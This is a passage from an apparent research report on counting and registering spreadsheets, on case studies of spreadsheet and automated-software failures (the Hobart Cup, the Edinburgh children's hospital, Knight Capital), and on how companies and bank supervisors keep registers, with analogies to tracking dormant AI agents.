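For *A Case Study of Spreadsheet Use within the Finance and Academic Registry*, Thorne and Hancock (2019) scanned the shared drives of a British university with around 1,000 staff and found 228,704 spreadsheets. The finance unit, with 15 full-time staff, had 39,311 of them, and the registry, with 35, had 39,006. Thorne and Hancock think a large percentage are no longer in active use, but there were too many to check.

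These totals count files, and an organisation has far fewer separate applications than files. McDaid and colleagues found that staff often did weekly or monthly accounts by copying the previous period's workbook and typing in new figures. Murphy describes companies that keep a folder for each month and so have 12 copies of January's results by December. The Enron e-mails contained 51,572 Excel attachments, but Hermans and Murphy-Hill found only 16,189 different files among them, and many of those were versions of one another. *Detecting and Predicting Evolution in Spreadsheets* (Jansen, Hermans and Tazelaar, 2018) cites a study that sorted 7,294 of these files into 360 groups, each descended from a single spreadsheet. The sorting relied on file names and made a fair number of mistakes, but the groups averaged 20 files, which suggests how far a count of files can exceed the number of applications.

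Some organisations put everything in one file. McDaid and colleagues found a workbook with 356 sheets, each for one week between late 2003 and 2011. It counts as one spreadsheet, although somebody had evidently been using it for more than seven years.

### How long a spreadsheet lasts

For *Supporting Professional Spreadsheet Users by Generating Leveled Dataflow Diagrams* (2010), Hermans, Pinzger and van Deursen interviewed 27 analysts at Robeco, a Dutch asset manager. The analysts' spreadsheets had an average lifetime of more than five years, the figure that researchers repeat most often, and an average of 13 users each. Eighty-five per cent of the analysts often passed a spreadsheet to a colleague, for instance because someone was leaving, and 70 per cent had trouble understanding the ones they received. Most of all, they wanted to know how the worksheets were related and which cells the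 formulas referred to.

The five-year figure comes from the recollections of 27 people at one company, but it has been cited as a general fact in later papers. Jansen and colleagues give it as the average lifetime of a spreadsheet, without mentioning where the interviews took place. Jansen and Hermans (2021) later write that "it is known" that spreadsheets last five years.

Other surveys give shorter lives. Thorne and Hancock asked university staff how long the spreadsheets they create typically last. Of the 37 who answered, 18 said weeks or months at most, and only six said more than two years. Baker and colleagues surveyed 1,597 people. Of the heavy users, who were experts who built large spreadsheets and considered them critical to their jobs, 70 per cent reported an average life of more than a year, while 56 per cent of light users reported less than a year. When asked whether their spreadsheets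 often became "permanent assets" of the organisation, 15.7 per cent of all respondents said yes, including 47.4 per cent of heavy users and 2.3 per cent of light ones. Most respondents were business-school graduates or on software companies' mailing lists, and Baker and colleagues do not claim that they are typical.

The short and long estimates can both be right. Suppose a department makes 100 spreadsheets every month, of which 90 last one month and ten last five years. The average life of a new spreadsheet is then about seven months. But the long-lived ones accumulate, so after five years the department has 90 short-lived files and 600 long-lived ones in use at any time, and their average lifetime is more than four years. Thorne and Hancock asked about the spreadsheets people create, which gives something like the first average. The Robeco analysts described the spreadsheets they worked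 with, which gives something closer to the second. The same effect arises whenever lifetimes vary widely, so a person may be right that most of the spreadsheets they make are throwaway files, even though most of those their department uses last for years.

### What a drive full of old files proves

A large stock of old spreadsheets shows that an organisation rarely deletes anything. At the university, 17 of the 36 people who answered said they rarely or never archived a spreadsheet. A large stock also makes it likely that nobody has an overview of it. When Thorne and Hancock asked who was responsible for managing spreadsheet risks, 32 of 37 people did not know.

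It does not prove that the organisation relies on those files. Most may be last year's copies, as the staff's own estimates of how long their spreadsheets last suggest. It also does not prove that the files are orphaned, since the owner of an old file may still work in the same office and remember it well.

The date a file was last changed is also a poor test of whether people rely on it. Someone may save a file by accident while looking for something else, and a table of exchange rates or staff grades can go unchanged for years while other workbooks read from it every day. McDaid and colleagues found that 26 per cent of the files in one department and 17 per cent in the other took data from another workbook. At the wholesaler, one daily bank report fed more than 250 others. Deleting files by age could break some of these links. Many were already broken because people had renamed or moved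 the files, or opened them from an e-mail. When McDaid and colleagues showed managers diagrams of the links, the managers were concerned to find that some led to older versions or to files from previous years. A link doesn't prove that a file is still needed either, because the workbook that reads from it may itself be abandoned.

In the university survey, 16 of 38 people said they usually begin a new spreadsheet by borrowing the design of an existing one. If the old spreadsheet has a wrong formula, the new one may have it too, and deleting the original would not correct the copy.

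Establishing that people rely on a spreadsheet requires finding out who reads its results and what they do with them, which none of these scans attempted. An organization may discover this reliance late. Thorne and Hancock recall a health trust that depended on an undocumented spreadsheet to manage its clinical contracts after the employee responsible had left. A count of files would not have distinguished that spreadsheet from any other.

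A count of AI agents would probably have similar weaknesses, since it too could include copies, trials and abandoned experiments. But an agent's run log can show that it is active, which a spreadsheet's date cannot do reliably.

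## Reported failures of forgotten spreadsheets and unattended software

A public failure can reveal that an organisation depended on a particular spreadsheet, which a drive scan cannot. An official investigation may then establish who knew what was wrong with the file and why nobody acted. EuSpRIG has kept a list of spreadsheet failures for about two decades. Much of it consists of ordinary mistakes in files that people were using every day, but a few cases show what can happen when the people who understand a spreadsheet leave.

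### How the collection was built

The list began with news stories. Patrick O'Beirne, a spreadsheet specialist who has chaired EuSpRIG, searched for them over many years, and Felienne Hermans, who interviewed the Robeco analysts, collated others. Thorne and Collins started with 101 cases from this archive and added 28 from a later search. They excluded duplicates, cases with no confirmed spreadsheet involvement, and a case about copying errors on a Babylonian clay tablet. They report excluding ten cases, which would leave 119, but they count 121 incidents from 1995 to 2026. The difference is too small to affect the argument. ChatGPT first grouped the older cases, then Thorne and Collins read each one, moved those it had misplaced, and settled on 12 categories.

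Three categories of everyday slips account for 71 of the incidents: 35 wrong formulas or faulty logic, 19 wrong entries, and 17 mistakes in moving or rearranging data. These slips occur throughout the period. In 1995 an accountant at Fidelity's Magellan fund left out a minus sign, which turned a $1.3 billion loss into a gain, and the fund had to withdraw a promised dividend. In 2024 Norway's sovereign wealth fund reported that a wrong date had cost it about $92 million. The damage is hard to predict from the type of slip. An error in one Pennsylvania county's spreadsheet ended with officials discovering about $330,000 in unexpected revenue.

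Thirty-two of the incidents are in categories that don't require a wrong calculation, including the one that Thorne and Collins consider the most serious of all. In 2022, hidden rows in a Ministry of Defence spreadsheet exposed the details of about 18,700 Afghan applicants, and the British government later ran a secret resettlement programme for those it judged to be in danger. These categories can still include wrong values, however. Six of the 32 incidents are failures of capacity or format. Excel's conversion of the gene name SEPT1 into a date would fit this category, and it leaves a wrong value in the cell without any miscalculation.

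Thorne and Collins assigned each incident to exactly one of 12 categories, none of which is for forgotten spreadsheets. The closest is governance, whose ten cases include Credit Suisse's £5.6 million fine in 2008 for relying too heavily on complex trading spreadsheets. Those ten cases are not a count of spreadsheets that lost their owners, because lost knowledge can also play a part in incidents placed in other categories. A 2009 case headlined "that representative doesn't work for the company anymore" is classified as a broken link, though the headline alone doesn't establish that the departure caused the mistake.

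### Why public reports cannot give a rate

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list, because the number of spreadsheets in use and the number of failures are both unknown. An error reaches the list only if somebody traces it to a spreadsheet, the story becomes public and a collector finds it. The chance of this probably varies a great deal between organisations. If the list captured one in 100 failures at public bodies and one in 10,000 at private companies, 50 listed cases of each would represent 5,000 public failures and 500,000 private ones.

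The totals also depend on how hard people searched. The original archive grew by three or four cases a year over 29 years, while the later search added 28, mostly from about two years of reports. The number of incidents rises from 16 in 1995–2009 to 36 in 2010–2014, then falls to 27 in the next five years. All 11 incidents dated 2010 carry Hermans's initials, so the rise probably owes a lot to one collector and is weak evidence that there were more bad spreadsheets in the early 2010s.

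Thorne and Collins call the list a public record, not a representative sample, and they describe the growth in hidden-data incidents, from one before 2010 to eight since 2020, as a rise in reported cases. Such accidents may have become more common, but a leak of personal data is also harder to keep quiet than a wrong total in a company's own budget. The list is more useful for showing how a failure develops than how often failures occur, especially where investigators have interviewed the people involved or compared old versions of the file.

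### A correction that left with the staff

The Hobart Cup, a 2,400-metre horse race in Tasmania, was run about 37 metres short on 8 February 2026 because the starting barriers were too far forward. Thorne and Collins attribute the mistake to a spreadsheet that left out what experienced staff knew about the starting point. *Investigation into the incorrect placement of starting barriers* (Carroll, 2026) is more critical. After 21 interviews, Carroll, Tasmania's racing integrity commissioner, concluded that the spreadsheet was wrong and that staff had known this for years.

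Racecourse staff sometimes move the inside rail outwards, which makes the route around the bends longer, so they have to move the start to keep the distance right. Tasracing, which runs racing in the state, had a spreadsheet of these adjustments, but the figures for 2,400-metre races at the Hobart course were wrong. From 2021 to 2025 the track staff ignored those figures and marked the start from their own knowledge. Carroll found no evidence that any 2,400-metre race in those years covered the wrong distance. None of the staff who knew about the error corrected the spreadsheet or told management.

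Two key members of the track staff resigned in late 2025, and Tasracing arranged an extended handover with on-the-job training. Witnesses gave conflicting accounts of what the two had said, but Carroll was satisfied that nobody had told their successors about the error. On the morning of the race, the new staff followed the spreadsheet, which Carroll considered reasonable.

Some people at the racecourse remembered where the barriers had stood in earlier years. As soon as the barriers were in place, the assistant starter and the barrier attendants thought they looked too far forward. At 4:40 pm, five minutes before the scheduled start, the starter telephoned a former track staff member, who was there as a spectator and confirmed the mistake. At 4:42 the starter called the chief steward, who had the power to postpone the race but let it go ahead. It began at 4:47. The winner's time was declared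 a race record, but Tasracing later retracted the record.

The workaround had kept the error hidden. Anyone who checked the results between 2021 and 2025 would have found races of the right length and might have concluded that the spreadsheet was fine. Only the people who ignored the spreadsheet knew it was wrong, and the error did no harm as long as they stayed. Carroll recommended that staff review and update the relevant documents before leaving key roles, with a manager's signature. This might have helped, but the two who resigned had already had an extended handover in which to mention the problem. It would have been safer to correct the spreadsheet in 2021, when staff found they couldn't trust it.

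### A figure that nobody could explain

People kept working on the faulty spreadsheet for Edinburgh's new children's hospital almost until the building was finished. The file, known on the project as the environmental matrix, was an Excel workbook with ventilation and other engineering requirements for 1,839 rooms and spaces. One sheet held guidance notes, another listed the types of room, and a third gave the figures for each room. For NHS Lothian's *Governance and Internal Controls* (2020), the accountancy firm Grant Thornton compared the versions that the health board had kept.

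The 2010 version correctly specified ten air changes an hour for critical care. It didn't cover four-bed rooms, because the early design had none. The health board then decided to have 20 four-bed rooms, three of them in critical care. The 2012 version specified four air changes an hour for every critical care room, although the guidance notes in the same workbook still listed ten. The auditors thought that somebody had copied the general figures for a four-bed room into the critical care section, according to BBC News' *Spreadsheet error led to Edinburgh hospital opening delay*.

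The health board had started the project with public capital, but from 2010 it planned to have a private company finance and build the hospital in return for annual payments. It reused the earlier design work and gave the workbook to the companies bidding for the contract. The engineers who had produced the workbook took no part in the bidding and did not know how the health board would use it. According to the Scottish Hospitals Inquiry's *Interim Report* (2025), they could have explained that the workbook was not a fixed statement of what the client wanted. A bidder who noticed the low figure could not ask them whether it was a mistake.

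Several people came close to finding the error. One bidder submitted a version with the right figure but lost the contract, and nobody questioned the winner's version as a result. In 2015 somebody, probably at the contractor, added the word "isolation" to the guidance note, which made ten air changes appear to apply only to isolation rooms. This removed the most visible sign that something was wrong. The contractor was supposed to mark all changes in red, but this one was unmarked. The following year a reviewer pointed out that the critical care rooms did not have the en-suite bathrooms shown in the workbook, but did not question their ventilation. By September 2017 the health board's team had made 50 review comments, none of them about air changes in critical care.

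In February 2019 the health board signed a settlement with the private company, accepting four air changes an hour. An independent tester certified the building as complete after checking it against the agreed design, which contained the error. The problem emerged in June, shortly before the children's hospital was due to open. The hospital opened in 2021 after a £16 million upgrade, according to BBC News' *Sick Kids opening delayed by unclear NHS design*. Thorne and Collins write that the error was in the spreadsheet for eight years, but the versions Grant Thornton examined indicate that it was closer to seven.

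The two investigations emphasise different causes. Grant Thornton called it a collective failure and could not identify a single event that caused it. The Scottish Hospitals Inquiry found that the ventilation problems would probably not have happened without the copying mistake, but also that many of the project's difficulties began when the health board reused the workbook without assessing the risks. These findings are compatible because the copying mistake put the wrong figure in the cell, and the lack of contact with the engineers made it harder for anyone to notice the error.

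People still knew about this spreadsheet, and its engineers were still around, but a procurement rule prevented the people using it from consulting them. An organisation can therefore lose the explanation of a figure even while constantly reviewing the file. Naming a new owner would not be enough if that person could not find out what the figure was meant to represent. The Inquiry also criticised the lack of advice from clinicians, who were better placed than engineers to say what each room was for.

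### Problems that people already knew about

A South African pension fund kept losing money after it learned of an error. In Polity's *Pension fund disputes could be caught in ‘perfect circle’* (2019), Graham Damant, a partner at the law firm Bowmans, describes a "hard-coding error" in the spreadsheet system that an actuary used to calculate members' balances. Hard-coding usually means typing a fixed number where a formula or a changeable input belongs. Over several years, the fund overpaid departing members by 40 million rand.

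The official who decides pension complaints held the actuary alone responsible and ordered him to pay the whole amount. A tribunal set the order aside and sent the case back, holding that the dispute was contractual and outside the official's powers. It also criticised the official for disregarding that the fund had recovered part of the money and had failed to stop the overpayments once it knew about the error. Damant's article is about legal procedure and does not explain why the payments continued. It mentions no departed expert, so the case is weak evidence about lost knowledge. It is better evidence that, as at Hobart, finding an error doesn't end the harm unless someone with the authority to stop the process uses it.

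JPMorgan's 2012 "London Whale" trading loss involved a risk model that divided by a sum where it should have divided by an average. The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so this kind of error halves the result and understates the risk. Thorne and Collins report from the bank's inquiry that the bank approved the model under pressure, that staff maintained it by copying and pasting by hand, and that the model lacked resources. The staff must have known that the model needed manual copying, so they had not forgotten it, and nothing in this account suggests that its author had left. The bank relied on the model for an important job without giving it the care that job required.

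Thorne and Collins contrast these cases with the Williams Formula One team, which in 2025 replaced a 20,000-cell Excel workbook used to manage car building with purpose-built systems. The workbook's limits had contributed to operational problems, and Thorne and Collins credit Williams with recognising that it had become critical before it caused a public disaster. However, a file used to build racing cars is hard to overlook, and the people waiting for parts would have noticed its problems. People have less reason to replace a spreadsheet whose errors look plausible. Other organisations may also have retired risky workbooks in time, but avoided disasters are rarely reported.

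### Unused code that began trading

In all these cases, people had to act on a figure before it could do any harm. Automated software can act by itself. One of the best-documented failures of this kind happened at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, on 1 August 2012. The software involved no AI, and professional programmers, not office staff, were responsible for it. But part of it had been unused for nine years when it started sending orders to the stock market.

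According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to trading venues. A function called Power Peg had once done part of this work. It counted the shares already traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where other software could still start it.

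In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the program, which left Power Peg unable to detect when an order was complete. Nobody retested it, and because it wasn't running, there were no bad results to notice. In 2012 programmers prepared new code for a trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. They reused the switch, or "flag", that had once activated Power Peg, intending to delete the old code at the same time. A technician then installed the new version on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the installation.

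When the market opened, seven servers worked correctly. On the eighth, the reused switch started Power Peg, which kept sending orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into four million trades. Knight was left with unwanted holdings worth $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and owed $3.15 billion worth of shares in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million.

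From about 8:01 that morning, one of Knight's systems sent a group of staff 97 e-mails that referred to the router and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on this warning in the hour and a half before trading began. Clearly naming the old function was of little use because the recipients were not expecting the message and had no instructions about what to do.

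Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market, so staff looked for the cause while it continued to trade. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which allowed Power Peg to start on those as well. Senior staff could see unusual positions accumulating in an account with a $2 million limit, but exceeding the limit didn't automatically stop trading. The monitoring screen didn't display the limit, so the person watching had to know it already.

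The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation, or retesting the code in 2005, could have prevented the incident. It also criticised Knight for responding too narrowly to earlier mistakes. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using data from a disaster-recovery test after the market opened. Knight fixed that system without considering whether others might also send mistaken orders. The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

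Knight's compliance department had also been trying to list the firm's systems and their controls. It began before a new rule on market access took effect in July 2011, but did not add one important trading desk until July 2012. The reviews that relied on this list did not cover unused code. A register of AI agents could have the same gap, because staff asked which agents they use may well leave out the ones they have stopped using, even if those agents can still act. A dormant agent could start again if somebody reused the schedule, mailbox or message that once triggered it. This is an inference from one piece of conventional software, but it doesn't depend on how an agent makes its decisions.

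### From quick fix to harm

These cases suggest a sequence in which someone makes a temporary fix, others come to rely on it, the person who understood it becomes unavailable, conditions change, and harm follows. This is an interpretation of a few well-documented failures, and it fits some better than others.

| Step | Hobart Cup | Edinburgh hospital | Knight Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary fix | Staff ignore a wrong figure and mark the start from their own knowledge | Engineers prepare a workbook as an easier reference tool for an early design | None; Knight leaves old code in place |
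| Growing reliance | Each 2,400-metre race depends on the unwritten correction | The contractor builds from the workbook's figures | None; Knight has stopped using the code |
| Loss of the person who understood it | Two key staff resign | The engineers take no part in the bidding | The SEC's order does not report one |
| Changed condition | New staff follow the spreadsheet | The funding changes and the design gains four-bed rooms | Knight moves the counter, then reuses the switch |
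| Harm | The race is about 37 metres short | The hospital opens two years late | Knight loses more than $460 million |

Hobart is the closest match, although the departure and the changed condition were almost the same event there. The spreadsheet and the track were the same as before, and the only change was in who read the figures. At Edinburgh the funding changed before anyone made the copying mistake, so the steps need not occur in a fixed order. The South African case includes reliance and harm, but Damant does not say whether the spreadsheet began as a temporary fix or whether anyone had left.

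Knight departs from the sequence because nobody had relied on Power Peg since 2003, yet it still cost the company more than $460 million. An error in a spreadsheet that nobody relies on usually does no harm, because nobody acts on the result. The purchasing clerk's agent is more like Power Peg, since it could go on annoying suppliers every Monday even if nobody in the company had read their replies for months. An organisation that looked only for the agents its staff depend on would miss it.

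## Companies that tried to register their spreadsheets

Some companies have tried to list the spreadsheets they depend on before one fails in public. Four published accounts, all by people who worked on the projects, describe what happened when managers and staff were asked which spreadsheets they used.

### What prompted the lists

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires managers of companies listed on US stock markets to report every year whether their controls over financial reporting work. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also give an opinion. If a spreadsheet produces a figure in the accounts, managers can hardly vouch for that figure without knowing the spreadsheet exists.

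In 2004 the accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) published advice on spreadsheets and section 404. According to *Controlling End User Computing Applications* (Chambers and Hamill, 2008), PwC suggested rating each spreadsheet by its complexity and by whether people used it for operations, analysis or financial reporting. A complex financial spreadsheet would rank as the riskiest. *Defining and Adopting an EUC Policy* (Turner, 2019) describes PwC's three levels of complexity. A simple spreadsheet only logs information, a medium one has simple formulas, and a complex one has complicated formulas, macros or links to other sources.

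Auditors' comments and actual errors also prompted companies to act. Chambers and Hamill worked at a mid-sized international bank whose external auditors had commented on its dependence on complex spreadsheets, particularly for its accounts. The bank replaced the spreadsheet that had drawn the comment, then started a wider project. In *End User Computing in AIB Capital Markets*, McGeady and McGouran (2009) attribute their project at a division of an Irish bank to laws such as Sarbanes-Oxley and more vigilant auditors. *A Practical Approach to Managing Spreadsheet Risk in a Global Business* (Lemon and Ferguson, 2010) describes a global energy firm with a trading arm, where a series of spreadsheet errors eventually caught the attention of senior executives. Turner's employer, the British financial mutual Wesleyan Assurance Society, had experienced no spreadsheet problems but wanted to avoid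 a large loss.

| Organisation | How it made the list | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| International bank (Chambers and Hamill) | Managers listed their own critical applications on a template | The bank got its first organisation-wide list, then suspended the project |
| AIB Capital Markets (McGeady and McGouran) | Each business unit's contact listed applications and discussed them in workshops | The project documented and tested the listed applications, and a coordinator kept the register |
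| Energy firm (Lemon and Ferguson) | Owners registered applications online | Consultants reviewed about 900 critical applications and repaired them where necessary |
| Wesleyan (Turner) | Managers assessed their departments, then the riskier departments assessed individual applications | Executives received an analysis of 158 applications, and yearly reviews began |

### Deciding what to include

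None of these companies wanted every spreadsheet on its register, so each had to decide which ones mattered. Chambers and Hamill chose not to use PwC's rating because transactions of more than €1 billion were common at their bank, and even a simple spreadsheet could cause a large loss. Shubbak and Thorne (2016), in *Development and Experimentation of a Software Tool for Identifying High Risk Spreadsheets*, found such a file while testing their own scoring method. It had only 360 cells and no macros, but contained amounts of about $469 million.

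The bank instead asked managers to list any application that met at least one of six criteria, such as being used in financial or regulatory reporting, being used to run a core business function, or being sent outside the bank. Another criterion covered anything that supported decisions about "actual or potential revenue generation", which a manager could read as including almost everything on a trading desk. Managers often needed help applying the criteria, and some listed too many applications while others listed too few.

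At AIB, the project team helped the business units decide which applications were critical but left the decision to them. Each unit's contact supplied 18 pieces of information about every application, then went through the list in a workshop with a team member and an outside consultant. Some contacts recognised during the workshop that an application they used every day was not necessarily critical to the business. In other units, executives made that decision later.

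AIB ended up with about five critical applications for every one that it would have classed as "Sox Tier-1", its term for an important application under Sarbanes-Oxley. A register limited to that class would have left out roughly four in five of the critical applications. The law had helped to get executives interested, but McGeady and McGouran found that mentioning it could put off the business users who had to fill in the templates, because complying with it had already taken them so much effort.

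By inference, the choice of criteria would matter just as much for AI agents. A register of tools used in financial reporting would leave out the purchasing clerk's agent because it only sends emails. The bank's criterion about material sent outside the organisation might have included it.

### Applications that nobody listed

Even with clear criteria, a register made by asking people can contain only what they recognise and are willing to report. Chambers and Hamill had to work hard to get managers to reply, and were still not sure they had heard about every important application. Some applications had become so much a part of daily work that staff no longer thought of them as applications. Managers assumed that others were somebody else's responsibility, and several highly critical applications were on nobody's list because nobody felt they owned them.

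Wesleyan had a similar difficulty. In April 2018 Turner's team spoke to about 200 managers and gave each of them a short template asking which process in their department had the most complex calculations or the greatest effect on the business. The team collected the last replies by walking around the building. In 46 replies, managers said they had no applications to assess, and in 69 more, that another manager's reply covered their area. Turner's percentages imply about 200 replies in total, so more than half named no application.

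Many of these replies may have been accurate, since a small team inside a larger department had no reason to repeat what the department reported, and some departments may have built no spreadsheets of their own. But if two managers each believed that the other was reporting a shared spreadsheet, neither would have reported it. Turner does not mention checking the 69 replies against the ones that were supposed to cover them. The bank had to cross-check its managers' lists, but Chambers and Hamill describe this as a way to remove duplicates and settle ownership.

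A tip-off led to one of Turner's discoveries, a system that staff ran through a cluster of spreadsheets to make up for the shortcomings of some very old IT systems. The team saw the manager the same day and learned that the only person who could look after the spreadsheets was leaving within a month. The department quickly found someone to train as a replacement, a few weeks before the spreadsheets would have been orphaned.

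Managers also had reasons to report less than they knew. At Wesleyan, resistance was greatest when a weakness had to go on the company's risk register, where internal auditors would see it and executives would eventually hear about it. AIB charged each business area for every application that the project repaired. Neither Turner nor McGeady and McGouran measured whether such scrutiny or charges made managers less willing to report applications, but they obviously could have that effect. Managers may also have sincerely believed they had nothing to report. Chambers and Hamill found that most accepted that spreadsheets were a risk to the bank as a whole, but few felt responsible for it because they believed their own applications were well controlled or unimportant.

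AIB tried to prevent disputes over ownership with a written rule. Business owners did not want to give up control of their applications, and the IT department did not want to become a "foster parent" to software it had not built. Under the new policy, the business owner is always responsible for the application, even if it runs on a technical platform that IT provides. The operational risk department decides whether a business area may develop critical applications at all. The policy makes a known owner's duties clear, but somebody still has to notice an application that has no owner. It is easy to imagine neither the purchasing department, which wanted the emails, nor the IT department, which runs the mailbox, taking responsibility for the clerk's agent.

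### Scanning every file or asking managers

Turner considered scanning Wesleyan's drives instead of asking managers, but thought it impractical. The company might have had several million files, of which only a few were in current use and fewer still needed an assessment. After a scan, the team would also have had to find the files' owners. The Accounting Operations department used thousands of spreadsheets to process transactions but only had to submit one of each kind. Asking managers took much less work because they could pick out the relevant files at once.

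In an experiment, Shubbak and Thorne's tool scanned 690 financial spreadsheets from a research collection in under 39 minutes. It counted cells and formulas, and detected features such as macros. But the files did not contain most of the measures of use and importance, such as how many people used a file and how often. In normal use, the tool would ask users for these details in a short survey. For the test, Shubbak and Thorne used default values instead.

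The tool estimated how much money a spreadsheet involved by finding the largest number formatted as currency. When Shubbak and Thorne changed one spreadsheet's formatting from "currency" to "general", its importance score fell from 53 to 20 per cent, although the amounts were the same. A scan can therefore give a critical spreadsheet a low score because of its formatting.

Tax inspectors at HM Customs and Excise, then a British tax authority, used another way to avoid examining everything. Butler (2008), in *Risk Assessment For Spreadsheet Developments*, explains how they decided which spreadsheets deserved a full inspection:

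1. They estimate how much money depends on the spreadsheet and what an error could lead to.
2. They judge how likely errors are by asking whether the developer understood the subject, wrote a specification, and tested and documented the work.
3. If the risk still seems high enough, they open the file and establish its size and complexity.
4. They inspect the formulas only if the money at risk justifies the time.

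The inspectors can stop after any of the first three steps, and they take the first two without examining the file in detail. This saves a lot of work, but it requires someone who can answer their questions, and an orphaned spreadsheet may have no such person. Butler treats a missing specification or documentation as a sign that errors are more likely, and it would make sense to treat the lack of anyone who can explain the file the same way.

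Asking managers is probably the better way to start, since it quickly identifies the applications they know to be important. But it cannot be the only way to find forgotten applications, because the bank's unowned applications were those that no manager reported. A scan could then find files missing from the register that people still open or other workbooks still read from. Chambers and Hamill similarly expected discovery software to inform the register without replacing managers' assessments. None of the four accounts compares the two methods in the same department, so they do not show how many applications each would miss.

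### Keeping the register alive

A register goes out of date as soon as somebody creates or abandons a spreadsheet. Lemon and Ferguson observe that in large organisations the people responsible for the register often don't use the spreadsheets. Someone in a central risk department has no particular reason to know that the trading desk replaced a workbook last week.

The energy firm addressed this by giving owners an online tool for registering new applications and updating existing entries. Line managers could see which applications supported the processes they were responsible for. Lemon and Ferguson write that this, together with training and monitoring, improved the register considerably. They give no figures, and their own consultancy, Protiviti, did the work. Letting owners update their own entries is sensible, but once an owner leaves, the firm depends on a line manager noticing that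 the register still lists that person.

Wesleyan reviewed every application on its register once a year. Each month, Turner's team asked the managers of applications due for review to confirm that the applications were still in use and fit for purpose. Replies in early 2019 showed that staff had stopped using some applications, which Wesleyan then retired, and that others had changed owners. This is the closest method in the four accounts to a routine check for applications that are orphaned or have an outdated purpose. However, a manager could confirm an application without opening it, and the team would not ask about it again for a year.

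Repairing the listed applications took far more work than listing them. At Wesleyan, recording one application in the pilots took about ten minutes. At the energy firm, bringing one up to standard took three to five working days on average. At that rate, 900 applications would take one person 2,700 to 4,500 working days, or roughly 12 to 20 years. The bank could not always add controls to a spreadsheet without rebuilding it. One file used a 400-line macro to compare trading records with the general ledger, and staff then made extensive corrections to the result by hand. The team had to rebuild the file before anyone could show that each step was under control.

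Work on this scale needs support from senior managers, and Chambers and Hamill's project lost it. A steering committee of department heads had guided the work at monthly meetings, but after far-reaching changes among the bank's executives, support for any central effort disappeared and the bank suspended the project. Everyone had agreed that individual managers owned the risk in their own departments. Somebody still had to maintain the common list, set standards and organise training, but neither the IT department nor the operational risk department was willing to. Chambers and Hamill concluded that getting the organisation to agree on how to deal with the applications was harder than finding them and reducing their risks, though that was challenging too.

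They do not report what became of the list. It started as spreadsheets that managers filled in, and someone had to chase the managers for updates. A register can evidently become orphaned, like the applications on it.

### What bank supervisors expect

Supervisors can keep pressure on a bank after its executives lose interest. Their expectations about registers mostly concern models, which here means methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory to produce estimates, such as the likely losses on a portfolio of loans.

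In April 2026 the US banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes keeping comprehensive information on models in development or use as "common industry practice" for banks. It sets no enforceable standard, and the agencies will not criticise a bank simply for departing from it. It excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic, generative AI and AI agents, and leaves banks to decide on suitable controls for these. The guidance would therefore not cover an ordinary budget workbook or the clerk's agent.

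The exclusion of agents may not last. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, the agencies said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. The OCC (2026) has also issued a framework for examiners who evaluate banks' use of AI. It covers agents and has sections on permitted use, accountability and documentation.

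British supervisors expect more of a register. Under the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which took effect in May 2024, banks that use their own models to calculate capital requirements should keep complete and accurate information on all their models. This includes decommissioned models, partly because the reasons for dropping one may help with the next. Knight Capital's unused code is perhaps another reason to list retired software. Each entry should compare the model's intended use with its actual use, and a named owner must keep the entry accurate. Spreadsheets that do not count as models can stay off the register, but the authority still expects documented controls over them. Its April 2026 amendments to the principles, set out in *Appendices to LIAF01/26* (2026), do not concern registers.

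Supervision and named owners do not guarantee accurate entries. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, describes cases in which a bank's register contradicted its own policy. For example, a policy might rate every AI model as at least moderately complex while the register listed AI models as low complexity. The authority also warned that missing or inaccurate information gives banks an incomplete view of their overall risk. It did not publish how many banks had these problems.

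### Whether the registers reduced errors or losses

None of the four accounts compares errors or losses before and after the register. Turner comes closest, reporting Wesleyan's ratings of its applications for March to May 2019. Wesleyan rated each application blue (no action required), green, amber or red (urgent action required). During those months, better controls moved some red applications to amber or green.

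These ratings are weak evidence that the spreadsheets became more accurate. Staff assessed their own applications, mostly by answering yes-or-no questions about things such as backups, version control, testing and documentation. A spreadsheet could score well and still contain a wrong formula. Accounting Operations also added many new applications during the period, all rated blue or green, which would have improved the overall ratings even if nobody had changed an existing file. Wesleyan had changed the rating formula a few months earlier so that an application could no longer be red if its failure would merely be inconvenient. The change was reasonable, but comparisons with earlier ratings could show an improvement where there was none.

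The other accounts report even less. Chambers and Hamill wanted to record the losses that errors caused, but had so far reported only the number of critical applications and the share that nobody checked for quality. Errors had prompted the energy firm's project, but Lemon and Ferguson do not report how many occurred afterwards. McGeady and McGouran withheld precise figures because they were commercially sensitive.

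The registers did uncover specific problems. Wesleyan's most urgent case was a database from 2003 that handled business of substantial value and no longer had anyone supporting it. It had apparently not caused any trouble, so an incident report would not have revealed it. Wesleyan started looking for a replacement once the database was on the register. The bank found that staff were putting considerable effort into reports that its central systems could easily have produced. Finds like these are a benefit, even without evidence that errors became less common.

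All four accounts come from insiders or consultants, each writing about a single organisation. None compares its organisation with a similar one that had no register, and companies whose projects went badly may be less likely to publish. The accounts therefore cannot establish how often registers fail or how much difference they make. They are more convincing about the obstacles, since people who ran a project have little reason to invent unlisted applications or uncooperative managers. All four organisations had finance or trading operations and attention from auditors or regulators, so a company without that pressure might struggle to get any replies.

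In a better test, an outsider would choose a department, find out which applications its staff use, and count how many are on the register. None of the four accounts reports such a check, although public auditors have examined some governments' registers of models and AI systems.

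## Official registers of models and AI systems, and what audits found

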